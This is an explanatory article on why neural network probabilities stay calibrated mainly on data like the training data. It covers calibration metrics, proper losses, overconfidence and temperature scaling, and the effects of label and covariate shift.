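# Why neural networks' probabilities are calibrated only on data like their training data

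## What do calibration and a shared distribution mean?

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes usually gives each class a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers adding up to 1. For a photograph it may output 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "toad". A classifier of this kind is called probabilistic. It is calibrated when, among all the cases where it gives a class a probability of 70%, that class is correct about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Training pushes a network towards calibration on data like the training data but not on other data, so a network that looks reliable in the laboratory can be badly overconfident in use.

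The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song et al., 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 in which a forecaster named Hallenbeck grouped 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Fifteen of them gave a probability between 40 and 49%, and rain followed eight of the fifteen, or 53%, so those forecasts were slightly too low. This kind of check requires many forecasts, because a single dry day after a forecast of 80% doesn't show whether 80% was the right number.

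People want calibrated probabilities because they act on them. A docter treats a patient with a 30% chance of disease differently from one with a 0.1% chance, though neither is likely to be ill. Silva Filho and colleagues calculate that if a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, raising the alarm only when the probability is above 4/(4+1) = 80% does the least harm on average. That threshold is right only if events given a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time.

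### Calibration belongs to a model and a distribution together

Write X for the input, Y for an outcome that is either 1 or 0, and f(X) for the probability that the classifier assigns to Y = 1. The classifier is calibrated if, for every value p that it outputs,

P(Y=1 | f(X)=p) = p.

The formula means that, among all the cases that receive the value p, the share with outcome 1 is p. The P on the left is a probability over a population of cases. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines it over the joint distribution of inputs and labels. This joint distribution, from which the cases come, is the data-generating distribution.

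A claim that a network is calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies on which cases. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe a system that takes a scan of the eye and outputs the probability of retinal disease. Suppose that at the hospital where engineers built it, 1,000 scans receive a probability of 80%, and 800 of those patients have the disease. A screening programme for the general public then installs the same software. There, 1,000 scans also receive 80%, but only 500 of those people have the disease. The function f has not changed, yet it is calibrated at the hospital and overconfident by 30 percentage points in the screening programme.

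With more than two classes, calibration can be defined in more than one way. The strictest definition covers the whole list of outputs, so among all cases that receive (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the three classes should occur in those proportions. Confidence calibration covers only the largest number in the list, called the network's confidence, and compares it with how often the top-ranked class is correct. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that this is a much weaker property. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, describes two classifiers that give the same top probability to "no creature" but divide the remainder differently between "person" and "animal". Confidence calibration treats the two outputs as equal, though a self-driving car might need to act differently on them. Much of the published work on neural networks nonetheless measures confidence calibration.

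### How to measure the gap

A network's outputs vary continuously, so two cases rarely receive exactly the same value, and nobody can compute the left side of the formula from a finite sample. Researchers usually sort predictions into bins instead, such as those between 0.6 and 0.8, and compare the average prediction in each bin with the average outcome.

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against predicted probability, and a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, because the event happens less often than predicted, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Guo and colleagues drew diagrams for two networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes. The points of LeNet, a five-layer network designed in the 1990s, lay close to the diagonal. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average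 confidence was well above its accuracy.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

Pavlovic works through nine pictures of cats, dogs and toads. With five bins of equal width, all nine predictions land in the upper three:

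| Confidence | Cases | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.6875 | 0.750 | 0.0625 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 |

The ECE is (2 × 0.045 + 4 × 0.0625 + 3 × 0.200) / 9, or about 0.104. The four predictions in the middle row are slightly underconfident and the three in the bottom row are overconfident, but the ECE counts both as error and doesn't show the direction.

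The ECE also depends on how the predictions are binned. It drops to 0.049 if all nine predictions go into a single bin, and rises to 0.176 with ten bins. The ten-bin figure becomes 0.236 if the prediction of exactly 0.70, which falls on a boundary, goes into the upper bin instead of the lower one.

Using only nine cases exaggerates the problem, but large samples have it too. Wide bins let overconfidence and underconfidence cancel, and *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) gives a short proof that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the apparent error but never raise it. Narrow bins can make the error look too large. A bin with one case has an accuracy of 0 or 1, so even a perfectly calibrated model shows a gap there. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) therefore compares cases with neighbouring predictions instead of using bins, though its guarantee holds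 only if the miscalibration does not fluctuate too wildly.

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) measured calibration error on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The usual 15 bins gave an error near 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) reports that the choice of bins can even reverse which of two models looks better calibrated. ECE is therefore safest for comparisons within one study that keeps the bins fixed, and even there a small difference may not be reliable.

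### Calibrated, sharp and accurate

A forecaster can have a perfect ECE without using any information about the input. If seven of ten pictures show cats, a rule that answers "cat, 70%" for every picture has an ECE of zero. The rule only gives the base rate, which is how often a class occurs overall. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, call such predictions perfectly calibrated but uninformative.

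It lacks sharpness, which is how far the predictions concentrate on particular outcomes. Unlike calibration, which also depends on the events, sharpness depends only on the forecasts. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) say the forecaster's goal is to be as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated. Accuracy is a separate measure, the share of cases in which the class given the highest probability is correct.

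An invented example shows that the three properties don't always occur together. Suppose it rains on ten of twenty days. One forecaster gives the base rate, a 50% chance of rain, every morning. A second, careful forecaster can tell wet days from dry ones fairly well and expresses some doubt. A third, bold forecaster makes the same predictions with no doubt.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
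|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% every day | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Careful | 90% on ten days (rain on nine), 10% on ten days (rain on one) | 90% | 0 | 0.09 |
| Bold | 100% and 0% on those same days | 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The bold forecaster is the sharpest and has the same accuracy as the careful one, but is not calibrated. ECE alone does not distinguish the careful forecaster from the one who only repeats the base rate.

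The last column gives the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower scores are better. (Brier's own version adds up the squares over all classes, which doubles the figures here.) Unlike ECE, the Brier score is a proper loss, meaning that its expected value is lowest for a forecaster who reports the true probabilities.

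Silva Filho and colleagues show how the score divides into a calibration loss and a refinement loss. Refinement loss comes from giving the same probability to cases that turn out differently. The bold forecaster's 0.10 consists of 0.01 calibration loss and 0.09 refinement loss, while the base-rate forecaster's 0.25 is all refinement loss. Some older papers use "sharpness" for the refinement part, but this differs from what Gneiting and colleagues call sharpness.

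### What it means for data to share a distribution

Most of the theory of calibration assumes that cases are independent and identically distributed ("i.i.d."). This means that every case is drawn from the same distribution, and the outcome of one case does not change the probabilities for any other. Rolls of a die meet both conditions, but successive frames of a video are not independent because each frame nearly repeats the last.

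Exchangeability is a weaker condition, which independent draws from one distribution always meet. Cases are exchangeable if we judge every ordering of them to be equally probable. Cards from a shuffled deck are exchangeable because the deck is equally likely to be in any order, but they are not independent, because drawing an ace makes the next card less likely to be an ace. Daily temperatures from January to June meet neither condition, since anyone could tell the true order from the reverse.

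Training and test data have a shared distribution when both come from the same data-generating distribution. Guo and colleagues assume this in one sentence before they turn to recalibration methods. *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) distinguishes the source distribution, which produced the training data, from the target distribution, which produces the cases the classifier is used on. For example, in credit risk, Tasche's field, a bank knows which of its past borrowers defaulted but will learn the outcomes of its current loans only later.

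Any difference between source and target is a dataset shift. The common kinds follow from the two ways to break up a joint distribution:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y).

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs P(X) changes while P(Y | X), the probability of each outcome given the input, stays the same. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained on the roads of San Francisco and then used in a Boston winter. The car's training data had no snow, but snow doesn't change what counts as a pedestrian.

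In label shift, the base rates P(Y) change while P(X | Y), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays the same. Influenza causes the same fever and cough in July as in January, but a much larger share of patients have it in January.

In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes. For example, after a steep rise in interest rates, borrowers default more often than last year's applicants with the same income and debts.

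The three kinds of shift overlap. A feverish patient is more likely to have influenza in January than in July, so label shift also changes P(Y | X). The new base rates fully determine this change, so the name "concept shift" is most useful for changes that base rates cannot explain. Real shifts also tend to combine more than one kind.

No set of probabilities can be right for an input whose true class is not one of the network's options. Rudner and Toner point out that if a bug is squashed across a postal code, a digit reader must still divide 100% among the ten digits.

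A shared distribution is also called statistical consistency, meaning that the training data and the test data are consistent with each other. Consistency has two other, unrelated meanings in the same literature. Guo and colleagues call the accuracy within a bin a consistent estimator, meaning that it approaches the true value as the sample grows. Gneiting and colleagues describe calibration itself as the statistical consistency between forecasts and observations.

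The claim that networks are calibrated only on data like their training data combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that a shared distribution is necessary, meaning that a network can be calibrated on the target distribution only if it was trained on that distribution. The second is that a shared distribution is sufficient, meaning that the trained network will be calibrated if the source and target distributions are the same.

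A shared distribution is neither strictly necessary nor strictly sufficient for calibration. A rule that always answers "cat, 70%" stays calibrated on blurred photographs or pencil drawings as long as 70% of them show cats. The ResNet of Guo and colleagues was overconfident on test images from the same distribution as its training images. A shared distribution may still be necessary to guarantee calibration in advance for a network that does more than repeat a base rate. It may also be sufficient if the training penalty, the amount of data and the flexibility of the network meet further conditions.

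## Why does training give calibrated probabilities on data like the training data?

The labels a network trains on contain no probabilities. A photograph is labelled "cat" or "dog", not "70% cat". The network can still learn to output probabilities because training lowers the average of a penalty, called the loss, over many labelled cases. With a proper loss, this average is lowest when the network outputs the true probabilities.

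### From yes-or-no labels to probabilities

Take one input x, and let q be the true probability that its outcome is 1. Suppose the network outputs v. Under squared error the penalty is (1 − v)² if the outcome turns out to be 1 and v² if it turns out to be 0, so the expected penalty at this input is

q(1 − v)² + (1 − q)v² = (v − q)² + q(1 − q).

Both sides multiply out to v² − 2qv + q. On the right, only (v − q)² depends on the network's output, and it is zero when v = q. The remainder, q(1 − q), is the variance of the outcome, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is for anyone who knows only x.

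*On Loss Functions Which Minimize to Conditional Expected Values and Posterior Probabilities* (Miller, Goodman and Smyth, 1993) gives the example of 100 patients who share a symptom, 90 of whom have a disease. If a network outputs 0.9 for all of them, its average squared error is 0.09, which is the variance of the labels. The error is 0.10 for an output of 1 and 0.25 for an output of 0.5. So an output of 0.9 gives the lowest error, even though every label is 0 or 1.

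Miller and colleagues mention a penalty that doesn't work like this, the fourth power of the error, (y − v)⁴. For the same 100 patients, its average is lowest at an output of about 0.675, so a network trained on it would understate the risk however much data it had.

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, also called log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Its expected value at x is

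−q log v − (1 − q) log(1 − v).

The slope of this expression with respect to v is −q/v + (1 − q)/(1 − v), which is zero only at v = q, where the expression has its minimum. Cross-entropy also splits into two parts, one that is zero at v = q and the entropy of the outcome, which doesn't depend on the output. It penalizes false certainty much more than squared error does. For the 100 patients, the expected loss is about 0.33 at an output of 0.9 and 0.47 at 0.99. At an output of exactly 1 it is infinite, because the model would have given zero probability to the actual outcome for the ten patients without the disease.

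With more than two classes, the network has one output per class, and the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The argument applies to each output separately.

If a model's output equals the true probability q at every input, the model is calibrated, because all the cases that receive the value p have a true probability of p, and in the long run a share p of them has outcome 1. But a calibrated model doesn't necessarily output q. For example, a forecaster who gives the base rate every morning is calibrated without knowing q for any particular day.

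### Where the training distribution enters

So far x has been a single input. Averaging over all inputs gives the expected loss of the whole network f:

E[(f(X) − q(X))²] + E[q(X)(1 − q(X))].

As Miller and colleagues state, each E is an average over the source distribution, which is the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes in the training data.

The source distribution affects the result through q(X), the probability of the outcome in the source population. For the retina software described earlier, q(X) is the rate of disease among hospital patients with a given scan. Minimising the loss moves the outputs towards that rate, not the rate among the general public.

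The source distribution also determines how much each error adds to the expected loss. Suppose 1% of the training cases come from very young patients, and the network's output is wrong by 0.3 for every one of them. This adds only 0.01 × 0.3² = 0.0009 to the loss. Inputs that the source never produces add nothing, so two networks can agree on every input that occurs in training, disagree on all others, and have the same expected loss. A network's outputs on those other inputs depend on its architecture and on how training happened to run.

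### The early statement of the result, and its conditions

Richard Duda and Peter Hart gave the two-class result for squared error in a 1973 textbook, and several researchers extended the result around 1990. Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, gave short proofs for any number of classes and for both losses, and explained when the result holds in practice. The "a posteriori probability" of their title is q, the probability of a class once the input is known. They wrote partly to correct the many researchers who treated outputs as yes-or-no values and took an output well away from 0 and 1 as a sign that the network needed more training. They pointed out that such an output may be correct, because the classes may overlap at that input.

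They gave three conditions for good estimates: enough training data, a network complex enough to represent the true probabilities, and training classes sampled at the correct base rates. The condition on base rates comes from Bayes' rule,

P(class | x) = P(x | class) × P(class) / P(x),

in which the base rate P(class) multiplies everything else. If engineers build a training set with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, the outputs will be right for a population where half the people are sick. (A user who knows the real base rates can correct for this afterwards by rescaling the outputs.) Richard and Lippmann also warned against choosing training examples because the network often confuses them. This distorts the distribution of inputs within each class, and it may not even reduce the number of errors.

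To check the proofs, they generated artificial data with known probabilities and a single numerical input per case. One problem had three classes, each following a bell curve. The other had two classes, each following a mixture of two bell curves, placed so that the classes alternated along the axis. They trained three types of network on 4,000 cases per class: an ordinary layered network with 24 hidden units, a network built from polynomials, and a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near particular points.

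The outputs of all three networks followed the true probabilities closely where inputs were common. The outputs for the different classes also nearly added up to one there, although nothing in the training forced them to. Where inputs were rare, the polynomial network's outputs varied erratically and the radial basis network's fell to zero, whatever the true probability was. The estimates also got worse when Richard and Lippmann cut the data to 3,000 and then 1,000 cases per class, or the hidden units to 12 and then 4. Changing the loss made little difference, although each loss needed a carefully chosen step size. They reported these results as graphs, without error figures. The simulated problem, with one input and thousands of cases, is also far easier than reading a medical scan, so the simulations illustrate the proofs but don't show that real networks meet the proofs' conditions.

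Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Calibrated and uncertain?* and got similar results. They generated two-class data with two inputs and known probabilities, then trained six methods, four of them based on neural networks, on 250 to 10,000 cases. All six were reasonably well calibrated on most of the test data, and they improved with more training data. In the tails, where data were sparse, the outputs were right only if the method's way of extrapolating happened to match the true probabilities.

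Those tail cases came from the same distribution as the training data, so a shared distribution does little to prevent miscalibration on rare inputs. Because these inputs are few, their miscalibration barely affects an ECE computed over the whole test set. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising from their few small datasets.

### Why real networks can still be overconfident

The derivation assumes that training minimises the expected loss, but a training run can only lower the average loss over a finite sample. This makes little difference for the 100 patients, since they all share one input and 90% of them are ill. But almost every photograph in a training set is unique, so the observed frequency of "cat" for each one is either 0 or 1. Even with a proper loss, a network flexible enough to treat every photograph separately gets the lowest loss on the sample, though not on the distribution,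 by giving 100% to every training label.

Guo and colleagues found this pattern in 2017, in the study of the overconfident ResNet described earlier. They trained networks on six image datasets and four text datasets, each split into training, validation and test sets. For CIFAR-100, the split was 45,000, 5,000 and 10,000 photographs. ECE, measured with 15 bins, was typically between 4 and 10%. The 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 had a much higher ECE, 16.53%, and an accuracy of about 72%. If it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 89%.

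This surprised Guo and colleagues, because a well-known 2005 study had found that neural networks gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. They looked for what had changed by varying one feature of the networks at a time. Calibration got worse with more layers, wider layers, batch normalisation (which rescales the signals inside a network during training) and less weight decay (a penalty that keeps the weights small). They did not claim that any of these caused the overconfidence.

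Their training curves do suggest how networks become overconfident. Partway through training on CIFAR-100, the cross-entropy on test images began to rise while the error rate was still falling, from 29% to 27%. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by becoming more confident. This extra confidence is often unjustified on new images, even though the top-ranked class is correct slightly more often. Stopping training when accuracy is best therefore tends to produce an overconfident network.

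### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues also found that a very simple correction removes most of the error. The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature:

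probability of class k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose the logits for cat, dog and toad are 3, 1 and 0. At temperature T = 1, which leaves the logits unchanged, the probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. At T = 2, they become 63%, 23% and 14%. Temperature doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. A very high temperature makes all the classes almost equally probable, and a temperature near zero gives the top class almost all the probability.

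To choose T, one freezes the network and finds the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the validation set. The network did not train on those images and could not memorise their labels, so its confident mistakes on them raise the cross-entropy sharply. The derivation from the start of this section applies here too, with one adjustable number instead of millions.

| Data | Network | Test error | ECE before | ECE after |
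|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | ResNet, 110 layers | 27.83% | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 44.92% | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | ResNet, 110 layers | 6.21% | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | ResNet, 152 layers | 22.31% | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| 20 News (news articles, 20 topics) | Deep averaging network | 20.06% | 8.02% | 4.11% |
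| Reuters (news articles, 8 topics) | Deep averaging network | 2.97% | 0.85% | 0.91% |

Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on nineteen combinations of a network and a dataset. It lowered the ECE in all except Reuters, where the ECE was already below 1%. More flexible corrections did not do better. Matrix scaling, which replaces T with a full table of weights, has about 10,000 adjustable numbers for CIFAR-100, but the validation set has only 5,000 images. Matrix scaling overfitted those images and raised the ResNet's ECE to 25.49%.

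Most of the miscalibration was therefore general overconfidence, which a single number, the temperature, could correct. Like training, this correction relies on the data used for fitting coming from the same source as the test data. Guo and colleagues drew their validation and test images from the same source, so the temperature they found may not suit images from a different one.

### What later networks showed

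Networks can be accurate without being as overconfident as those of 2017. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, three recent families were more accurate and better calibrated than the older networks, even before temperature scaling. Two of these, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, don't use convolution, the sliding-filter operation that earlier image networks relied on. The third, BiT, is a kind of ResNet.

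Some of the older pattern still held within most families, where the larger networks had a slightly higher ECE after temperature scaling, although they were also more accurate. BiT networks trained for longer were also more accurate and less well calibrated. But size could not explain the differences between families, since at equal accuracy the Vision Transformers were better calibrated than BiT networks of any size.

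More data did not explain the differences either. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT networks pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. After temperature scaling, one network's ECE was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%, respectively. They speculated that architecture was responsible for the differences.

Networks of the older design are still miscalibrated. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) trained three ResNets on CIFAR-10 and found ECEs of roughly 3 to 4% before any correction, not far below those Guo and colleagues found on the same dataset nine years earlier.

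A dataset usually records one label per case, even where people disagree. Dogah's main finding is that fitting a temperature to these single labels, as is usual, gives probabilities that match the spread of human answers less well than fitting it to the full spread. He tested this on photographs each labelled by about 50 people, and on pairs of sentences for which 100 people had judged whether the second followed from the first. On held-out cases, the temperature fitted to single labels gave a worse Brier score against the human answers in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The average difference was only 0.003 for photographs but 0.079 for sentences, where people disagree more.

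This is a preprint by a single author. Its models are much smaller than today's largest, and on one of the two sets of sentences they were right only about half the time. But the basic point doesn't depend on the exact figures. "What most people would answer" and "what a randomly chosen person would answer" are different outcomes, with different probabilities given the same input. Training on the first and testing on the second therefore changes the data-generating distribution, even if the photographs stay the same.

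### When is a network nearly calibrated?

The derivation guarantees calibration for a network that reaches the lowest possible expected loss, but no real network does. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) showed in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a much weaker condition is enough. For any loss whose expected value is lowest only at the true probability, a network is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment based only on its output lowers its expected loss. One such adjustment is changing every output of 90% to 80%.

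Among the cases that a network assigns the same probability v, the single value that minimizes a proper loss is the fraction of cases whose outcome is 1. A calibrated network's v already equals that fraction. If the network is not calibrated, replacing each v with the actual fraction lowers the loss.

The three weather forecasters from the previous section illustrate this. The bold forecaster can replace 100% with 90% and 0% with 10%, which lowers the Brier score from 0.10 to 0.09. Relabelling can't help the base-rate forecaster, who would have to look at the sky to lower the score.

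Real networks are at best close to calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also proved an approximate version for two classes. It allows only smooth adjustments, in which nearby outputs receive nearly the same correction. The post-processing gap is the most that such an adjustment can take off the expected squared error. Smooth calibration error is a relative of the ECE that needs no bins. It is the largest value of E[(Y − f(X)) × η(f(X))] over all smooth functions η with values between −1 and 1, so it measures how well one could predict the direction of the network's errors from its outputs alone. The result is

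(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error).

For example, if no smooth adjustment can lower the squared error by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. To see why the left side holds, suppose some η gives the value β. Adding β × η(f(X)) to each output changes the expected squared error by −2β² + β² × E[η²]. Since η is at most 1 in absolute value, the loss falls by at least β².

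A similar result holds for cross-entropy when the adjustment acts on the logits, as temperature scaling does. For the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues report that temperature scaling lowered the cross-entropy on test images from 1.50 to 1.04. Dividing the logits by a single number could hardly have lowered the cross-entropy that much if the network had been close to calibrated.

Some models cannot make the necessary adjustments, even with unlimited data from the right distribution. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve. Half the cases belong to class 0, with inputs spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half belong to class 1, with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. An S-curve can't follow those steps. Between −1 and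 1 it outputs a range of values, although the true probability there is constant, and the fitted model is severely miscalibrated. Logistic regression could also produce a flat line at 50%, which would be perfectly calibrated, but the sloping curve has a lower loss, so training selects it.

Deep networks are less restricted, since a few extra layers can make almost any smooth adjustment to the output. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that many deep networks are well calibrated because, if such a simple adjustment would noticeably lower the loss, either training would already have found it or the developers would have added a layer and trained again. They prove a version of this for an idealised procedure that minimises the expected squared error plus a small penalty λ for each unit of complexity. If an adjustment adds at most one unit, the smooth calibration error of the result is at most √λ.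 They only conjecture that ordinary training behaves like this procedure.

For simplicity, they also assume that training minimises the loss on the distribution itself, not on a sample. This assumption excludes the memorising that led to the overconfidence of 2017, and they use it to explain why older and newer networks differ. Older image networks fitted small datasets perfectly, so their training loss could be low even when their loss on new cases was not. Newer models train on so much data that the two losses are nearly equal, especially when training uses each example only once, as is common for language models. The BiT results of Minderer and colleagues don't fully fit this explanation, because 300 million images gave no consistent improvement over 1.3 million. The quantity of data is probably only part of the explanation.

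Drawing the test data from the training distribution is therefore not enough to ensure calibration. A network is calibrated on a distribution if no simple adjustment of its outputs would lower its expected loss on that distribution. For the hospital scans to which the retina software gives 80%, changing the output to 50% would raise the squared error from 0.16 to 0.25, so training on hospital data would never make that change. For the scans given 80% in the screening programme, the same change would lower the error from 0.34 to 0.25.

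## Which changes in the data break calibration, and by how much?

The retina software's outputs of 80% were accurate at the hospital but 30 points too high in the screening programme. How much calibration a network loses depends on how the source and the target differ. If the base rates change, anyone who knows the new rates can calculate the error. A change in the mix of inputs may do no harm. If the probability of the outcome given the input changes, the error can be almost any size and may be undetectable in unlabelled data.

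### Label shift

Researchers sometimes change the base rates on purpose. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, describe a case-control study that recruits equal numbers of people with and without a disease. A network trained on data from such a study will give probabilities of disease that are too high for an ordinary clinic, where far fewer people are ill.

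In label shift, P(X | Y) is the same in the source S and the target T. Bayes' rule gives

P_S(x | y) = P_S(y | x) × P_S(x) / P_S(y),

and the same equation holds with T in place of S. Since the left sides are equal, the right sides are too, and solving for the new probability gives

P_T(y | x) = P_S(y | x) × [P_T(y) / P_S(y)] × [P_S(x) / P_T(x)].

The last factor is the same for every class, so it only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability of a class is therefore proportional to its old probability times the ratio of its new base rate to its old base rate.

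Suppose a network trained at 50% prevalence outputs 0.9 for a patient in a clinic where the prevalence is 5%. For "ill", the formula gives 0.9 × 0.05/0.50 = 0.09. For "healthy", it gives 0.1 × 0.95/0.50 = 0.19. The two add up to 0.28, so the correct probability of illness is 0.09/0.28, or about 0.32.

Counting people gives the same answer. Suppose the network outputs only 0.9 or 0.1, each for half of its training population, and is perfectly calibrated on that population. Then 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people get 0.9. Among 1,000 people at the clinic, 50 are ill and 950 are healthy, so 45 ill people and 95 healthy ones get 0.9. Of those 140 people, only 32% are ill. Of the 860 people who get 0.1, five are ill. The ECE has risen from 0 to 0.16.

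The error varies a lot with the output:

| Output of a network trained at 50% prevalence | Correct probability at 5% | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.094 |
| 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| 0.81 | 0.183 | 0.627 |
| 0.90 | 0.321 | 0.579 |
| 0.99 | 0.839 | 0.151 |
| 0.999 | 0.981 | 0.018 |

Label shift hardly changes probabilities very close to 0 or 1, because the evidence in the input outweighs the base rate. A network that can tell the classes apart almost perfectly, and whose high confidence is justified, therefore loses little calibration.

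The correction also never changes the order of the cases. Tasche points out that label shift therefore leaves the AUC unchanged. This popular measure of a classifier's quality is the chance that a randomly chosen ill person gets a higher output than a randomly chosen healthy one. A clinic that checked only the AUC would find nothing wrong with the network in the table.

Better training would not prevent this error, because it occurs even when a classifier outputs the exact source probabilities. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives an example of such a classifier on a problem with two overlapping classes. The classes were equally common in the source, but class 1 made up 80% of the target. By the formula, between 73% and 86% of the target cases with outputs between 0.4 and 0.6 belong to class 1. If the classifier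 had stayed calibrated, the share would have been about half.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also prove that the correction doesn't require exact probabilities. It works equally well with the frequency of each class in a bin of cases with similar outputs. A case's bin depends only on its input, so if the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, the fraction of its cases in each bin does too. The correction can therefore take a network that is calibrated on the source and make it calibrated on the target.

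Saerens and colleagues tried the formula on a real network, with ten hidden units, trained on 500 artificial cases from each of two classes. On test sets where one class made up only 10% of the cases, 90.1% of the uncorrected predictions were right, on average over ten runs. Correcting the outputs with the true base rates raised this to 94.0%. At the training proportion of 50%, the correction had nothing to do, and accuracy stayed at 87.0%. (Methods also exist for estimating the new base rates when nobody knows them.)

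The formula assumes that the inputs within each class stay the same. Label shift alone could explain why the retina software's 80% came to mean 50%, for example if the prevalence was 20% at the hospital and about 6% among the general public. But screening also finds disease earlier, when the signs on a scan are fainter. Ill people's scans then look different from those of ill people at the hospital, so the formula no longer gives the right answer.

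### Covariate shift

A model that outputs the true probability q(x) for every input stays calibrated under covariate shift. The shift changes how common each input is but not q(x), so inputs with the same output still have the same true probability, whatever their mix. For this reason Tasche calls covariate shift "rather benign in principle".

A model that is only calibrated has no such protection. Suppose the retina software outputs 0.7 for two kinds of scan, those with visible bleeding and those with only faint spots. The rate of disease is 0.9 for bleeding and 0.5 for spots. If the hospital sees equal numbers of both, the overall rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the software is perfectly calibrated. Another clinic uses the same software, and the disease rate for each kind of scan is the same, but 10% of these scans show bleeding and 90% show spots. The overall rate there is 0.1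 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54, so the software is overconfident by 16 points. With the proportions reversed, the rate would be 0.86, and the software would be underconfident by the same amount.

In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) study this hidden variation, called grouping loss. Under squared error, it is the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same output. For the bleeding and the spots at the hospital, it is 0.2² = 0.04. The ECE at the hospital is zero with or without grouping loss, so a perfect reliability diagram doesn't show how the model will behave when the mix changes.

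#### Why real networks are vulnerable

A network learns from a finite sample, and neither training nor temperature scaling ensures that its probability is right for each input. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, built a small example of what can happen, using points in a plane as inputs. The source and target points came from bell-shaped distributions with different spreads, but the probability of a positive outcome depended on horizontal position in the same way in both.

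Pampari and Ermon trained a small network on a limited number of source points, so that it learned this relationship badly. They then recalibrated it on held-out source data with isotonic regression, which replaces the outputs with observed frequencies without changing their order. After recalibration, between 70% and 80% of source points with outputs between 0.7 and 0.8 were positive, as they should be, but nearly 100% of target points with the same outputs were positive. They add that recalibrating on source data can worsen a model's calibration on the target. They chose the network to fail, so the example shows how the failure works but not how often it happens.

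Perez-Lebel and colleagues looked for grouping loss in real networks. They took images to which a network gave similar confidence, sorted them into groups by the network's internal features, and compared the share of correct answers in each group. If the average is 70% but one group has 60% and another 80%, the network gives similar confidence to cases where its accuracy differs. They chose the groups using one half of the data and counted correct answers in the other half, because otherwise chance differences would look like real ones.

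Of 15 networks trained on ImageNet photographs, most had substantial grouping loss on a collection of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of object. Recalibration didn't remove it. After isotonic regression, one network, ConvNeXt, was calibrated on average but still strongly overconfident on some images and underconfident on others. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the networks had little or no measurable grouping loss. Similarly, a language model that matched questions to topics had grouping loss on topics missing from its training data, but no detectable grouping loss on the topics it had trained on.

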